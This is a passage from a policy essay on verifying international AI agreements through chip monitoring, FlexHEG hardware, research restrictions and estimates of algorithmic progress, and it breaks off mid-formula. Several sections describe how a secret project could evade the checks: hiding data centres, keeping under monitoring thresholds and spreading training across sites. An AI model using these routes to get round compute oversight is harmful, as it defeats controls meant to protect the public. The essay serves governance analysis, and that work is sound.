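Therefore chips and chip factories are the most durable basis for an agreement, even if no particular threshold is.

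The second premise comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which compares computing power with the other ingredients of AI, and with the finished model, on four properties. One is excludability, which means that an owner can stop others from using the thing.

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
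| Computing power | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Skilled people | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

Once someone publishes a method, a government can't take it back. Sastry and colleagues give the example of RSA, an encryption method that the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. A trained model is hard to find because running one copy takes few chips and thieves can steal the file. Chips, by contrast, come from a supply chain that rivals can't quickly duplicate. The machines that print the finest circuits took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

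Research most directly threatens the assumption that the most capable AI needs a great deal of computing power. The UN Scientific Advisory Board noted that the amount used to train frontier models had doubled about every six months for a decade. If training took a thousandth of the computing power, counting chips would be just as easy but would reveal much less about who could build a dangerous model.

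Sastry and colleagues concede that computing power becomes somewhat less governable each year, because training needs fewer operations, each operation costs less, and developers may learn to spread training over several sites. They argue that how much this matters depends on whether an agreement is about relative or absolute capability. The computing power needed to match a particular model, such as GPT-4, keeps falling. But developers with the most chips also benefit from better methods, and the computing power needed to build the most capable model has kept rising. An agreement to monitor frontier developers could therefore continue to cover only a few large chip owners.

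That reply doesn't work for a cap such as MIRI's, which is meant to keep everyone below a fixed level. The leaders would stop advancing under the cap, while catching up with them, or secretly passing them, would keep getting easier. So the second view is more convincing for agreements that slow the frontier down than for agreements that stop it.

Even Scher and Thiergart, whose appendix supplies the first view, recommend tracking chips over looking for data centres. A cluster of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and they think a state could hide it, perhaps by powering it with a naval reactor. More than 80% of data-centre electricity goes to work other than AI, so inspectors who started from buildings would spend much of their time in the wrong ones. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that matter for AI chips, so inspectors could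 track each chip from the factory onwards.

The most encouraging overall finding comes from Harack and 26 co-authors, who concluded that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics. Rules for developing and running AI in data centres could be verifiable within a few years, given serious effort. In one scheme they describe, states would install simple, single-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and build a data centre, verified by both sides, where computers could check sensitive records without revealing them. Some other agreements would need only hardware that already exists.

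This is good evidence that states could build the checks. It is weaker evidence that the checks would keep working, because the finding concerns AI in data centres and so depends on dangerous work still needing a data centre. Single-purpose monitoring hardware is easier for a suspicious government to inspect than a complicated chip, but it is presumably also harder to adapt.

### Rules that change after the chips are installed

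The FlexHEG design, which seals a secure processor in with each AI chip, is meant to let the checks adapt. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) suggest that the processor could require a software update every three months or so and stop the chip if none arrives. Several states would have to sign an update before the chips accepted it, and they could shorten the interval if research sped up. The deadline works only if the chip can track the date, so *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists accurate timekeeping among the requirements.

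Besides lowering a ceiling, an update could set a low training limit for only one type of model, if researchers found that type much riskier than others. It could also have the chips encrypt a finished model so that it runs only on other approved chips. That would partly answer the worry about stolen and copied models, since a thief couldn't run the model on ordinary hardware.

*Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) agrees with the first view that AI progress is unpredictable but draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that chips should continuously check compliance with the rules, and that states should be able to reprogram them. Nuclear inspectors can decide how often to visit by calculating how long a state would need to make enough uranium for a bomb. Nobody can do that calculation reliably for AI, because new abilities can appear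 with little warning. Computations also leave no physical trace for a later inspection to find.

People would still need to protect the hardware. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose an international body that would keep a registry of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres, oversee production, and take apart a random sample of finished devices. If it tested one device in 1,000, it would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 sabotaged devices at that stage. Rivals who didn't trust a common design could put two security processors in each device, one from each side, and have the device lock if the two disagreed. Aarne and Petrie also expect the line between AI chips and other chips to be imperfect, and want states to monitor and renegotiate it.

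Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that their system would govern only AI that needs the most computing power, because determined groups will always find some chips outside it. They add that adapting the checks to new technology might be slow and expensive, although they hope AI programming tools will reduce the cost. In their sketch of how the system might develop, some AI systems design new ways to verify workloads, and others use at least as much computing power to look for flaws in those methods. Automated research would then speed up improvements to the checks as well as attempts to defeat them.

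They also report a simple model of whether states would keep such an agreement. It suggests that an agreement could be stable under three conditions:

- Detection is quick enough that a cheat has at most a 75% chance of winning the race.
- States believe that uncontrolled AI development carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe.
- Winning is worth no more than about 1.5 times as much to them as keeping the current balance of power.

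A rough calculation shows how the conditions fit together. Count the current balance as worth 1, and both defeat and catastrophe as worth 0. At the limits of all three conditions, cheating is worth

0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01

or almost exactly as much as complying. If better algorithms helped a secret project to move faster and raised its chance of winning to 90%, cheating would be worth about 1.2, and the agreement would no longer be stable. The numbers are only illustrative, but the model does show that research can undermine an agreement without breaking a single chip. It only has to shorten the time between the start of cheating and victory.

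Updates still depend on agreement between rivals. If the chips stop when no update arrives, a state could shut down everyone's chips by blocking an update. Aarne and Petrie propose a baseline set of rules to fall back on. That would keep the chips running, but it wouldn't make the old rules suit new training methods.

### Third view: chip checks need limits on research beside them

Like the second view, the third holds that chips are the right place to begin. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is the clearest statement of the third view, and its reasoning can be set out in five steps.

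1. AI becomes more capable through more computing power and through better methods.
2. Limits on chips and training runs restrain only the first.
3. If methods keep improving, the smallest group of chips worth monitoring keeps shrinking, until it includes ordinary consumer computers.
4. Governments may be unable to monitor those computers, and should not want to.
5. Few people can do frontier research, so states can restrict it well enough to matter.

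Therefore an agreement needs limits on research as well as checks on chips, and the chip checks buy only limited time without them.

### What the draft agreement would do

The draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP and monitors training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, but it sets a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for further training of existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many were free to download. Because these models can't be recalled, the lower ceiling is meant to limit how much anyone can improve them.

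States would have 120 days to find and register every group of chips above the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, and would update the register at least every 90 days. The draft counts chips as one group if they share a building, work together over a network, or have links between them faster than 25 gigabits a second. It also limits their total memory. The network rule and the memory limit are partly meant to make it harder to train one model across many small groups.

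The thresholds can change. A technical body would test models trained in the monitored range to learn how much capability a given amount of computing now buys. If delay would be dangerous, its director could change a threshold immediately for 30 days. Keeping the change for longer would require approval from an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, either of which could veto it. The draft therefore allows a faster response than a quarterly software update, but it has the same problem if one side prefers the old threshold.

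The draft restricts four kinds of research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI
- distributed training that would let developers work outside monitored facilities, or training methods designed to evade the thresholds
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The last two are relevant because a chip that does more work with less electricity makes a data centre easier to hide. The technical body would decide which projects to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted as long as it didn't make AI more capable in general.

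### Why its authors restrict research

Scher and colleagues describe research restrictions as normally a bad idea. They give three reasons for making an exception.

In the first view, progress is steady. By one estimate, the computing power needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in about two and a half years a single H100 could do work that takes 16 today. States could lower the permitted number of chips to keep up, but the limit would soon cover equipment that ordinary people own.

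Sudden progress worries them more than steady progress, which would at least let the technical body see the agreement becoming unstable. A single large advance might leave the thresholds far too high before anyone noticed. They cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

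Finally, someone might find a way to build powerful AI that is completely unlike current methods and needs far fewer chips. Thresholds based on today's training would then be of little use. Scher and colleagues point out that people learn from much less data than AI models do, which suggests that much better methods exist.

The case for restricting some research is strong if the aim is to hold AI at a fixed level for decades, as it is in the draft. The case is weaker if the aim is a short pause or a limit on the pace of progress. A government that wants two more years to prepare might accept some algorithmic progress in return for an agreement that is less intrusive and easier to negotiate.

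### The objection that research is hard to see

Research is harder to observe than chips, since an idea may need only a few people and an ordinary computer. Sastry and colleagues rate algorithms as hard to detect and hard to keep others from using. They also argue that civil liberties rightly limit how far governments can control researchers.

Scher and colleagues reply that frontier research depends on few people. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier work. The head of one Amazon AI laboratory said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with the computing budget for a frontier model. Governments could interview these people, keep track of where they work, place auditors in organisations whose work is close to the banned research, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A ban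 would have some effect even without perfect detection, because most researchers want legal, paid work and would leave the field if it offered neither.

The chip checks would also help enforce the research limits. Training runs in the monitored range could use only methods on an approved list, and inspectors would read the code. If they found a new method, it would be evidence of forbidden research. This works only for declared runs, because a state that made a discovery in secret would presumably use it on secret chips.

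Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with common hardware might escape notice, but they think intelligence agencies would probably detect large projects. This distinction is reasonable, but if a small group can make the kind of sudden advance that worries Scher and colleagues, the agreement remains exposed to it.

Each side has some historical support. Scher and colleagues cite American export rules that held back private work on encryption until 1996. Sastry and colleagues cite the failure to restrict RSA. Together the cases suggest that governments can slow the use of an idea for years without keeping the idea itself secret. Such a delay might be very useful to an agreement that needs time.

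Automated research weakens this reply, which depends on people doing the research. The draft tries to stop AI development before systems can automate it, and warns that if such systems already exist, governments will have to control how people run them as well as how they train them. In August 2025, its authors thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up research substantially. Since then, models have become strong at the engineering half of AI research. A 2027 version of the draft would probably need checks on inference. Scher and colleagues expect these to be more invasive and say it is unclear how difficult they would be.

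### Why the first and third views fit together

Aaron Scher co-wrote both the appendix behind the first view and the draft agreement behind the third. The two are consistent, because the appendix is about the threat to verification if highly capable AI arrives, and the draft is a plan to prevent that. If the plan worked, the hardware would not have to withstand the attacks that the appendix describes.

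The draft also allows for slow hardware development by relying on inspectors at first. They would have continuous access to the chips, and any chips they couldn't verify would stay off. Scher and colleagues think secure on-chip mechanisms would take another two to five years to develop, and fitting them to existing chips would take one or two more if states already knew where those chips were. Limits on research are meant to keep the thresholds meaningful in the meantime. But the plan can do less the longer governments wait to begin, and Scher and colleagues say later progress could make it insufficient.

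The second view also comes from an overlapping group of people. Scher is one of Harack's co-authors, as is Onni Aarne, who helped write the FlexHEG reports. Scher also took part in the expert discussion behind the UN brief. Where these works agree, it is partly because some of the same people wrote or advised on them, so their agreement should count for less than agreement among independent teams.

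### Five facts on which the views part

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much intrusion a government should accept to reduce a given risk. Much of the rest depends on five factual questions.

1. How fast is the computing power needed for a given capability falling? The second view can cope with a steady fall, at least for agreements that only slow the frontier. The third view expects even a steady fall to defeat a fixed cap. The first view is most convincing if automated research makes the fall much faster.

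2. Can developers spread training over many separate sites? If they can, searching for large data centres will no longer be enough. Supporters of the second view would then depend on the chip registry, and the draft agreement would depend on its ban on such research.

3. Can a checker still tell what a chip is doing as training methods change? The draft agreement suggests using slow connections between chips to allow inference while preventing training, which suits the algorithms of 2025. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that their processor can separate permitted from forbidden work only if the computations themselves differ.

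4. Would new chips or broken safeguards come before states can replace the hardware? The first view says that they probably would, once AI is capable enough. The second relies on software updates and on how hard it is to copy the chip industry. The third uses inspectors until better hardware is ready, and restricts research on chips to gain time.

5. Do rules on chips and factories outlast rules on models? The second view predicts that they do, because chips are easier to find and harder to copy. Ball's argument is less of a challenge to this than it seems, since a compute threshold is a rule about models, even when chips do the counting. The third view expects rules on chips to last longer too, but not long enough unless research slows down.

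## How fast the computing power needed for a given capability is falling

A ceiling on training compute works until better methods bring the capability that its authors feared underneath it. Three numbers determine how long that takes. Let C be the number of operations that the capability needs today, T the threshold, and a the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows each year. After t years the capability needs only C/a^t operations, so it reaches the threshold after

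t = ln(C/T) / ln(a)

years. Suppose the capability needs 10^26 FLOP today and the threshold is the 10^24 FLOP of MIRI's draft agreement. Efficiency then has to improve a hundredfold. At 3x a year that takes about 4.2 years, and at 6x a year about 2.6. If research moves twice as fast as in the 6x case, each calendar year contains two years of the old progress, so efficiency grows by 6 × 6 = 36x a year and the ceiling lasts about 1.3 years.

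The same arithmetic works for chips. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 3.1 × 10^21 in 90 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore occupy about 32,000 H100s for 90 days, and a run of 10^24 FLOP about 320. If developers keep to 90-day runs, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would come within reach of smaller groups of chips after these periods:

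| H100s needed | Why the number matters | 3x a year | 6x a year | 36x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About the smallest data centre that satellites reliably detect | 1.1 years | 0.7 years | 0.3 years |
| 320 | Equals MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 16 | Largest unmonitored group in MIRI's draft | 6.9 years | 4.2 years | 2.1 years |

Satellites stop being useful first, within about a year even at the slowest rate. That fits Koopmanschap and Barten's conclusion that the search for hidden chips fails before the other controls do. Governments could respond by lowering the threshold, but the faster research moves, the less time they gain. A tenfold cut adds 2.1 years if the computing power needed falls 3x a year, and less than eight months if it falls 36x a year.

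### Estimates from past models

Scher and Thiergart take the 3x figure from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to predict text equally well had halved about every eight months. Their 95% interval is 5 to 14 months, so a hundredfold reduction would take between 2.8 and nearly 8 years. The data end before AI systems did much research.

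The 6x figure comes from a broader comparison. Researchers usually measure AI with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, but each benchmark soon becomes too easy to separate the best models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 of them into a single scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assumed that

expected score = σ(α × (capability − difficulty))

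where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100% and α sets how steeply scores rise on a given benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty gets half the marks. A computer then finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores at once. Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it keeps up to date.

When old and new models are rated on one scale, an analyst can estimate how much less compute a later model needs to match an earlier one. For example, if one model took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and another reached the same level two years later with 10^24, the compute needed fell 36-fold in two years, or 6-fold a year. Ho and colleagues estimate a rate of roughly 6-fold a year, which they consider higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them.

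Benchmark scores probably overstate somewhat how capable later models are, because developers tune models for well-known tests and test questions leak into training data. Later models are also more likely to reason at length before they answer, which moves some of the computing from training to inference. A single number also can't describe a model fully. In the same data, Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that involves images. A cheat who wanted one narrow ability might therefore need more or less compute than the average estimate.

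Cheaper hardware adds to the problem by changing who can afford the operations a model needs, though it doesn't change how many are needed. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as many operations each year. Combined with efficiency gains of 3x a year, this cuts the cost of a given capability by a factor of 3.9 a year, so a hundredfold fall in cost takes 3.4 years, compared with 4.2 from efficiency alone. If efficiency improves 6x a year, the same fall takes 2.2 years with cheaper hardware included. Scher and Thiergart conclude that monitoring must either cover more and more computing power over time or start out broad.

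### Anthropic's disclosure about its own training runs

The value of C matters as much as the value of a, and outsiders have probably set it too high. AI companies usually keep the compute behind their models secret. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, and many with considerably less. McCandlish said that outsiders tend to overestimate the figure, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

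The claim covers "most" of the models released in 2026, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", but not Anthropic's unreleased models. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish confirmed that the count includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov, another forum member, replied there that the wording allows the strongest models, in the Mythos and Fable lines, to have used more than 10^26.

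Even with those limits, the disclosure implies that a compute ceiling would last less time. If a capability near the frontier needs 10^25 FLOP rather than 10^26, MIRI's threshold lasts 2.1 years if the compute needed falls 3x a year, 1.3 years at 6x and under eight months at 36x. The first row of the table changes even more. Any run below about 3 × 10^25 FLOP can already be done in 90 days on fewer than 10,000 H100s, so some of this year's Claude models may have needed no more chips than would fit in a building that satellites could miss.

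According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that a developer with no limit on its internal research might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run. But he also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies still need enormous amounts for experiments, reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data (training data written by other models).

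Counting only the computing power used in the final training run leaves out what was used for experiments and for generating synthetic data. A cheater who can get the methods and data elsewhere needs chips only for the final run. A secret project that starts from nothing also needs chips for the research, so it would be considerably larger and easier to find than the formula suggests.

Since June, Anthropic has proposed that rules for large developers start at 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26. According to IT之家, McCandlish thinks this would affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

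### The fall in pretraining loss during 2026

Two weeks earlier, on 22 November, OpenAI had published a different kind of evidence, the pretraining loss of 13 of its models from GPT-3.5 onwards, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code. Pretraining loss measures how well a model compresses text before reinforcement learning begins (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

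METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to these figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. 机器之心 gives METR's range for the speed-up as roughly 4 to 10 times. On the fitted lines, loss fell more in the nine months after February than in the three years before.

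This factor of seven shouldn't go into the formula, because both better methods and bigger models lower loss, and OpenAI's figures don't separate the two. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum member gw argues that ordinary causes could explain most of the bend. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If the company fixed its pretraining, applied two years of human research and then used its idle computing power for a few larger runs, loss would drop sharply without much help from automated research. gw presents this as the default explanation, not as established fact.

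Anthropic's own curve supports an acceleration much smaller than a factor of seven. According to 机器之心, the loss of the company's models fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, an average of 0.020 a year. Fable 5.2, its best released model, had a loss of 0.237, and its strongest unreleased model in November reached 0.225. Between April and November, loss fell at about 0.043 a year, roughly twice the earlier pace, although the comparison mixes release dates with internal ones.

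Loss also doesn't measure much of what makes a model useful. Three successive Claude Sonnet models, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index rose from 130 to 140.5. Reinforcement learning probably accounts for much of that rise. In 2026, by contrast, the loss of OpenAI's models fell much faster, but METR found no comparable jump in the index.

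For an agreement, it matters when the computing power needed for a capability falls, as well as how fast it falls on average. If gw is right, two years of improvements reached OpenAI's models within months, mostly through human work. A technical body that adjusted thresholds by following the trend would have seen little change for years and then had to act very quickly.

### How much automated research has added

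The best evidence on automated research comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assesses whether the company's models are improving faster than before and how much of the change is due to AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's method. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

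The central estimate uses Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, including scores for unreleased models. Since October 2025 those scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Overall, METR judges the speed-up to be a factor of about two, and it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

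The time that a ceiling lasts shrinks in proportion to the speed-up. Starting from efficiency gains of 6x a year, METR's estimates give these times for a hundredfold improvement:

| Speed-up | Where the figure comes from | Efficiency gain per year | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Lowest of METR's alternative analyses | 7x | 2.3 years |
| 1.4 | All developers' models included | 12x | 1.8 years |
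| 1.9 | Central estimate for Anthropic | 30x | 1.4 years |
| 2.9 | Highest of the alternative analyses | 180x | 0.9 years |

These times assume that a speed-up in benchmark scores means an equal speed-up in algorithmic efficiency, which is a strong assumption. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that efficiency must have sped up more, because capability grows through both better methods and larger training runs. If training runs grow no faster than before and overall progress doubles, progress in methods must more than double, perhaps to 2.5 or 3 times its old rate. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

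However, the index covers well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. METR also notes that Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. And a rise in frontier scores does not directly measure how much computing power someone would need to reproduce last year's model.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, according to Chan and Huamani's (2026) Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Outsiders can't follow most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, including the reasons for the 80% estimate. Anthropic said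 it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a thread that a pseudonymous blogger started in 2024 and returned to after METR's report, offers a rival explanation. Anthropic's progress on the index roughly doubled in speed in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic got the same one-time benefit from reasoning models that OpenAI had gotten earlier. These models are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced them, and coding agents were too weak then to explain that speedup.

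Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this some support. It found that capability had accelerated on three of its four measures by April, and attributed the change to reasoning models. METR itself accepts that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. METR's 80% figure is about why progress is still fast now.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looks only at public Claude models could see a one-time jump in 2026, with progress at the old rate before and after it. The scores of unreleased models fit that pattern less easily, but they don't rule out nostalgebraist's version of the one-time explanation, in which reinforcement learning caused a lasting change of slope.

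Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that this implies researchers get at least twice as much done, if the code is as good and as concise as before. That is a big assumption, because AI systems can easily write more code than a task needs. Kwa was giving a personal opinion, which some colleagues dispute.

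The most reasonable reading is that the pace of progress doubled at Anthropic over the past year, and that AI probably contributed a good deal to this. It is too early to assume the same speed-up elsewhere. METR understood that AI systems could not yet make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this might change soon. The 36x case therefore describes people working with AI, and efficiency could rise faster if AI systems take over more of the work.

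An outside checker may not be able to learn the value of a from a company's public reports. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with non-public data and found that the public report understated the acceleration. METR also judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold in July. A checker who relied on the public report would have expected a ceiling to last longer than it would. METR needed eleven weeks of access to make a better assessment, and a rival government would have trouble getting that much access.

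### Whether limiting chips would slow research

An agreement that takes away chips also slows the search for methods that need fewer chips, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. This might help keep chip limits effective. If the effect is strong, a would be much smaller under an agreement than it is today, and the times above would be too short.

Cotra uses a simple economic model to estimate how much computing power matters. It treats labour and computing power for experiments as equally important, so that

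rate of progress in methods ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

Labour here includes work by people and AI systems. If computing power stays the same, doubling the rate of progress takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra therefore infers that AI had to speed up labour at Anthropic 4 to 9 times to double overall progress. The figure may now be about 10, because easy ideas run out faster when research speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

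In the same model, if an agreement cut the chips available for experiments to a tenth while AI made labour ten times as productive, the two changes would cancel out and methods would improve as fast as before. If the amount of labour stayed the same, Dean and Larsen's cut in research from 66% of a company's computing to 20% would slow progress to about 55% of its earlier rate, so efficiency gains would fall from 6x a year to 2.7x.

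However, AI systems that do research also need chips. As they replace people, a cut in computing power reduces the labour available for research as well as the number of experiments. If AI systems did all the work, cutting the chips for research to a tenth would also cut the rate of progress to a tenth. Automation could therefore make chip limits more effective at slowing research, as long as the limits cover the chips that run these AI systems. More efficient models would weaken this effect over time by getting more research out of each chip.

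The bottleneck had a large effect in earlier estimates. The essay *My picture of the present in AI*, which predates METR's report, estimates that engineers are working 1.6 times as fast but that overall progress is only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. This is because engineering is only part of research labour, labour is only one input to better methods, and better methods are only part of progress. But such reasoning seems to have led people to expect too small a speed-up. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

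METR found no shortage of computing power or data holding Anthropic back. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) concludes from this that nothing obvious would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The finding is weaker evidence about progress under an agreement, because Anthropic had plenty of chips and its experience can't show what would happen if it lost most of them. Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

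Efficiency gains could also slow because some methods give their full benefit only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design in which each piece of text passes through only part of the model. It might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10^25 FLOP. In that case, part of the progress measured in the past would have come from growing training runs, and that part would stop if the runs stopped growing.

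Davidson thinks that growth in the scale of training runs accounts for only a small part of the algorithmic progress that companies measure. He guesses that they measure it every few months, and training runs grow little in that time. He wants companies to publish the data that would show how large the effect is.

He asks whether AI research could set off runaway progress at a company that keeps its existing chips. An agreement would instead force developers to use much smaller training runs, so it matters more how a method's savings vary with scale. A method that saves a lot of compute at 10^26 FLOP may save much less at 10^24, so estimates from the frontier could overstate how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls below the ceiling. If efficiency at the smaller scale grew by 4x a year instead of 6x, the hundredfold gain would take 3.3 years instead of 2.6.

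Barnett found, though, that many useful ideas need very little hardware, so chip limits would probably slow research a good deal without stopping it. An agreement would fare best if the limits covered the inference chips that automated researchers run on as well as the chips that train new models.

### Who stays ahead when training gets cheaper

Lennart Heim, Konstantin Pilz and Nicholas Brown distinguish two effects of training methods that need less compute. The access effect is that more people can reach a given capability. The performance effect is that whoever has the most compute can use the same methods to reach greater capabilities, and so stays ahead.

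Suppose a leading company trains with 10^26 FLOP and a hidden project with 10^24. Both use the same methods, which become 6x more efficient each year. After 2.6 years, the hidden project can match the company's original model. By then the company, still using 10^26 FLOP, has a model that would have taken 10^28 FLOP with the original methods, so it is still ahead by a factor of 100.

A rule about the frontier can therefore keep working, as Sastry and colleagues argue, but the same reasoning does not apply to a rule about a fixed level of danger. If a model becomes dangerous once it can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, it is just as dangerous when the hidden project has it 2.6 years later, even though the leading company has more capable models by then.

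The performance effect also does more to keep leading projects ahead than to preserve the length of their lead. A project with a hundredth of the leader's computing power would reach a given capability 4.2 years after the leader if the computing power needed falls 3x a year, but only 1.3 years after if it falls 36x a year. Governments would have that long to prepare after seeing the capability at the frontier. They might fix vulnerable software or stockpile vaccines, but faster AI research would not make either task three times faster.

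backslashN applies this worry to Plan A, a proposal under which developers could safely publish their algorithmic progress because governments would monitor every group of chips large enough to exploit it. The monitored projects would have to stay far enough ahead before smaller, unmonitored ones became dangerous. With most of this year's Claude models below 10^26 FLOP, backslashN fears that the moment is close or has already come.

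An agreement that stops the leading developers from advancing removes the performance effect. Under MIRI's draft, nobody could train above 10^24 FLOP, but an owner could keep 16 H100s unmonitored. Those chips could be used secretly to do about 5 × 10^22 FLOP of training in 90 days, a twentieth of the ceiling. If methods still improved by 3x a year, the owner could match the best permitted model after 2.7 years. At 6x it would take 1.7 years, and at 36x about ten months. The owner would be breaking the rules but wouldn't need smuggled chips or a hidden building.

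The performance effect also depends on everyone having the same methods. Anthropic's disclosure suggests they don't, since some of its models advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP and the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls 6x a year, a secret project with a hundredth of the leader's computing power could match the leader if its methods were 2.6 years ahead. At 36x a year, a lead of 1.3 years would be enough.

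## Whether training can be spread over many separate sites

More efficient training reduces the number of chips that a secret project needs. If those chips could also be spread across different towns, inspectors would have no large building to look for. Developers have usually kept training chips together because chips that train the same model exchange enormous amounts of data.

The standard way to split training among groups of chips is data parallelism. Each group holds a copy of the model and works on a different part of the training data. After every batch, each group calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to change the model's parameters to reduce its errors. The groups average their gradients and all make the same change, which keeps the copies identical. A gradient is about as big as the model, and the groups exchange gradients after every batch.

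Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long this would take over home internet connections that upload 60 megabits a second. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, so each exchange would take about eight days. With one exchange per step, its roughly 235,000 training steps would have taken about 5,000 years. Data centres use far faster links. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) puts them at hundreds of gigabytes a second between chips in one server and tens of gigabytes a second between servers.

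The chips also wait for each other at every step, so one failure can stop them all. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days.

### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, lets each site work alone for long stretches. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) developed the method at Google DeepMind and describe it in *DiLoCo*.

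1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for H steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site works out how far its parameters have moved and sends the difference.
4. The sites average these differences.
5. They use the average to update the shared model, and every site starts again from the new version.

If θ stands for the shared parameters at the start of a round, θₘ for those of site m after H steps, and M for the number of sites, the average difference is

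Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θₘ)

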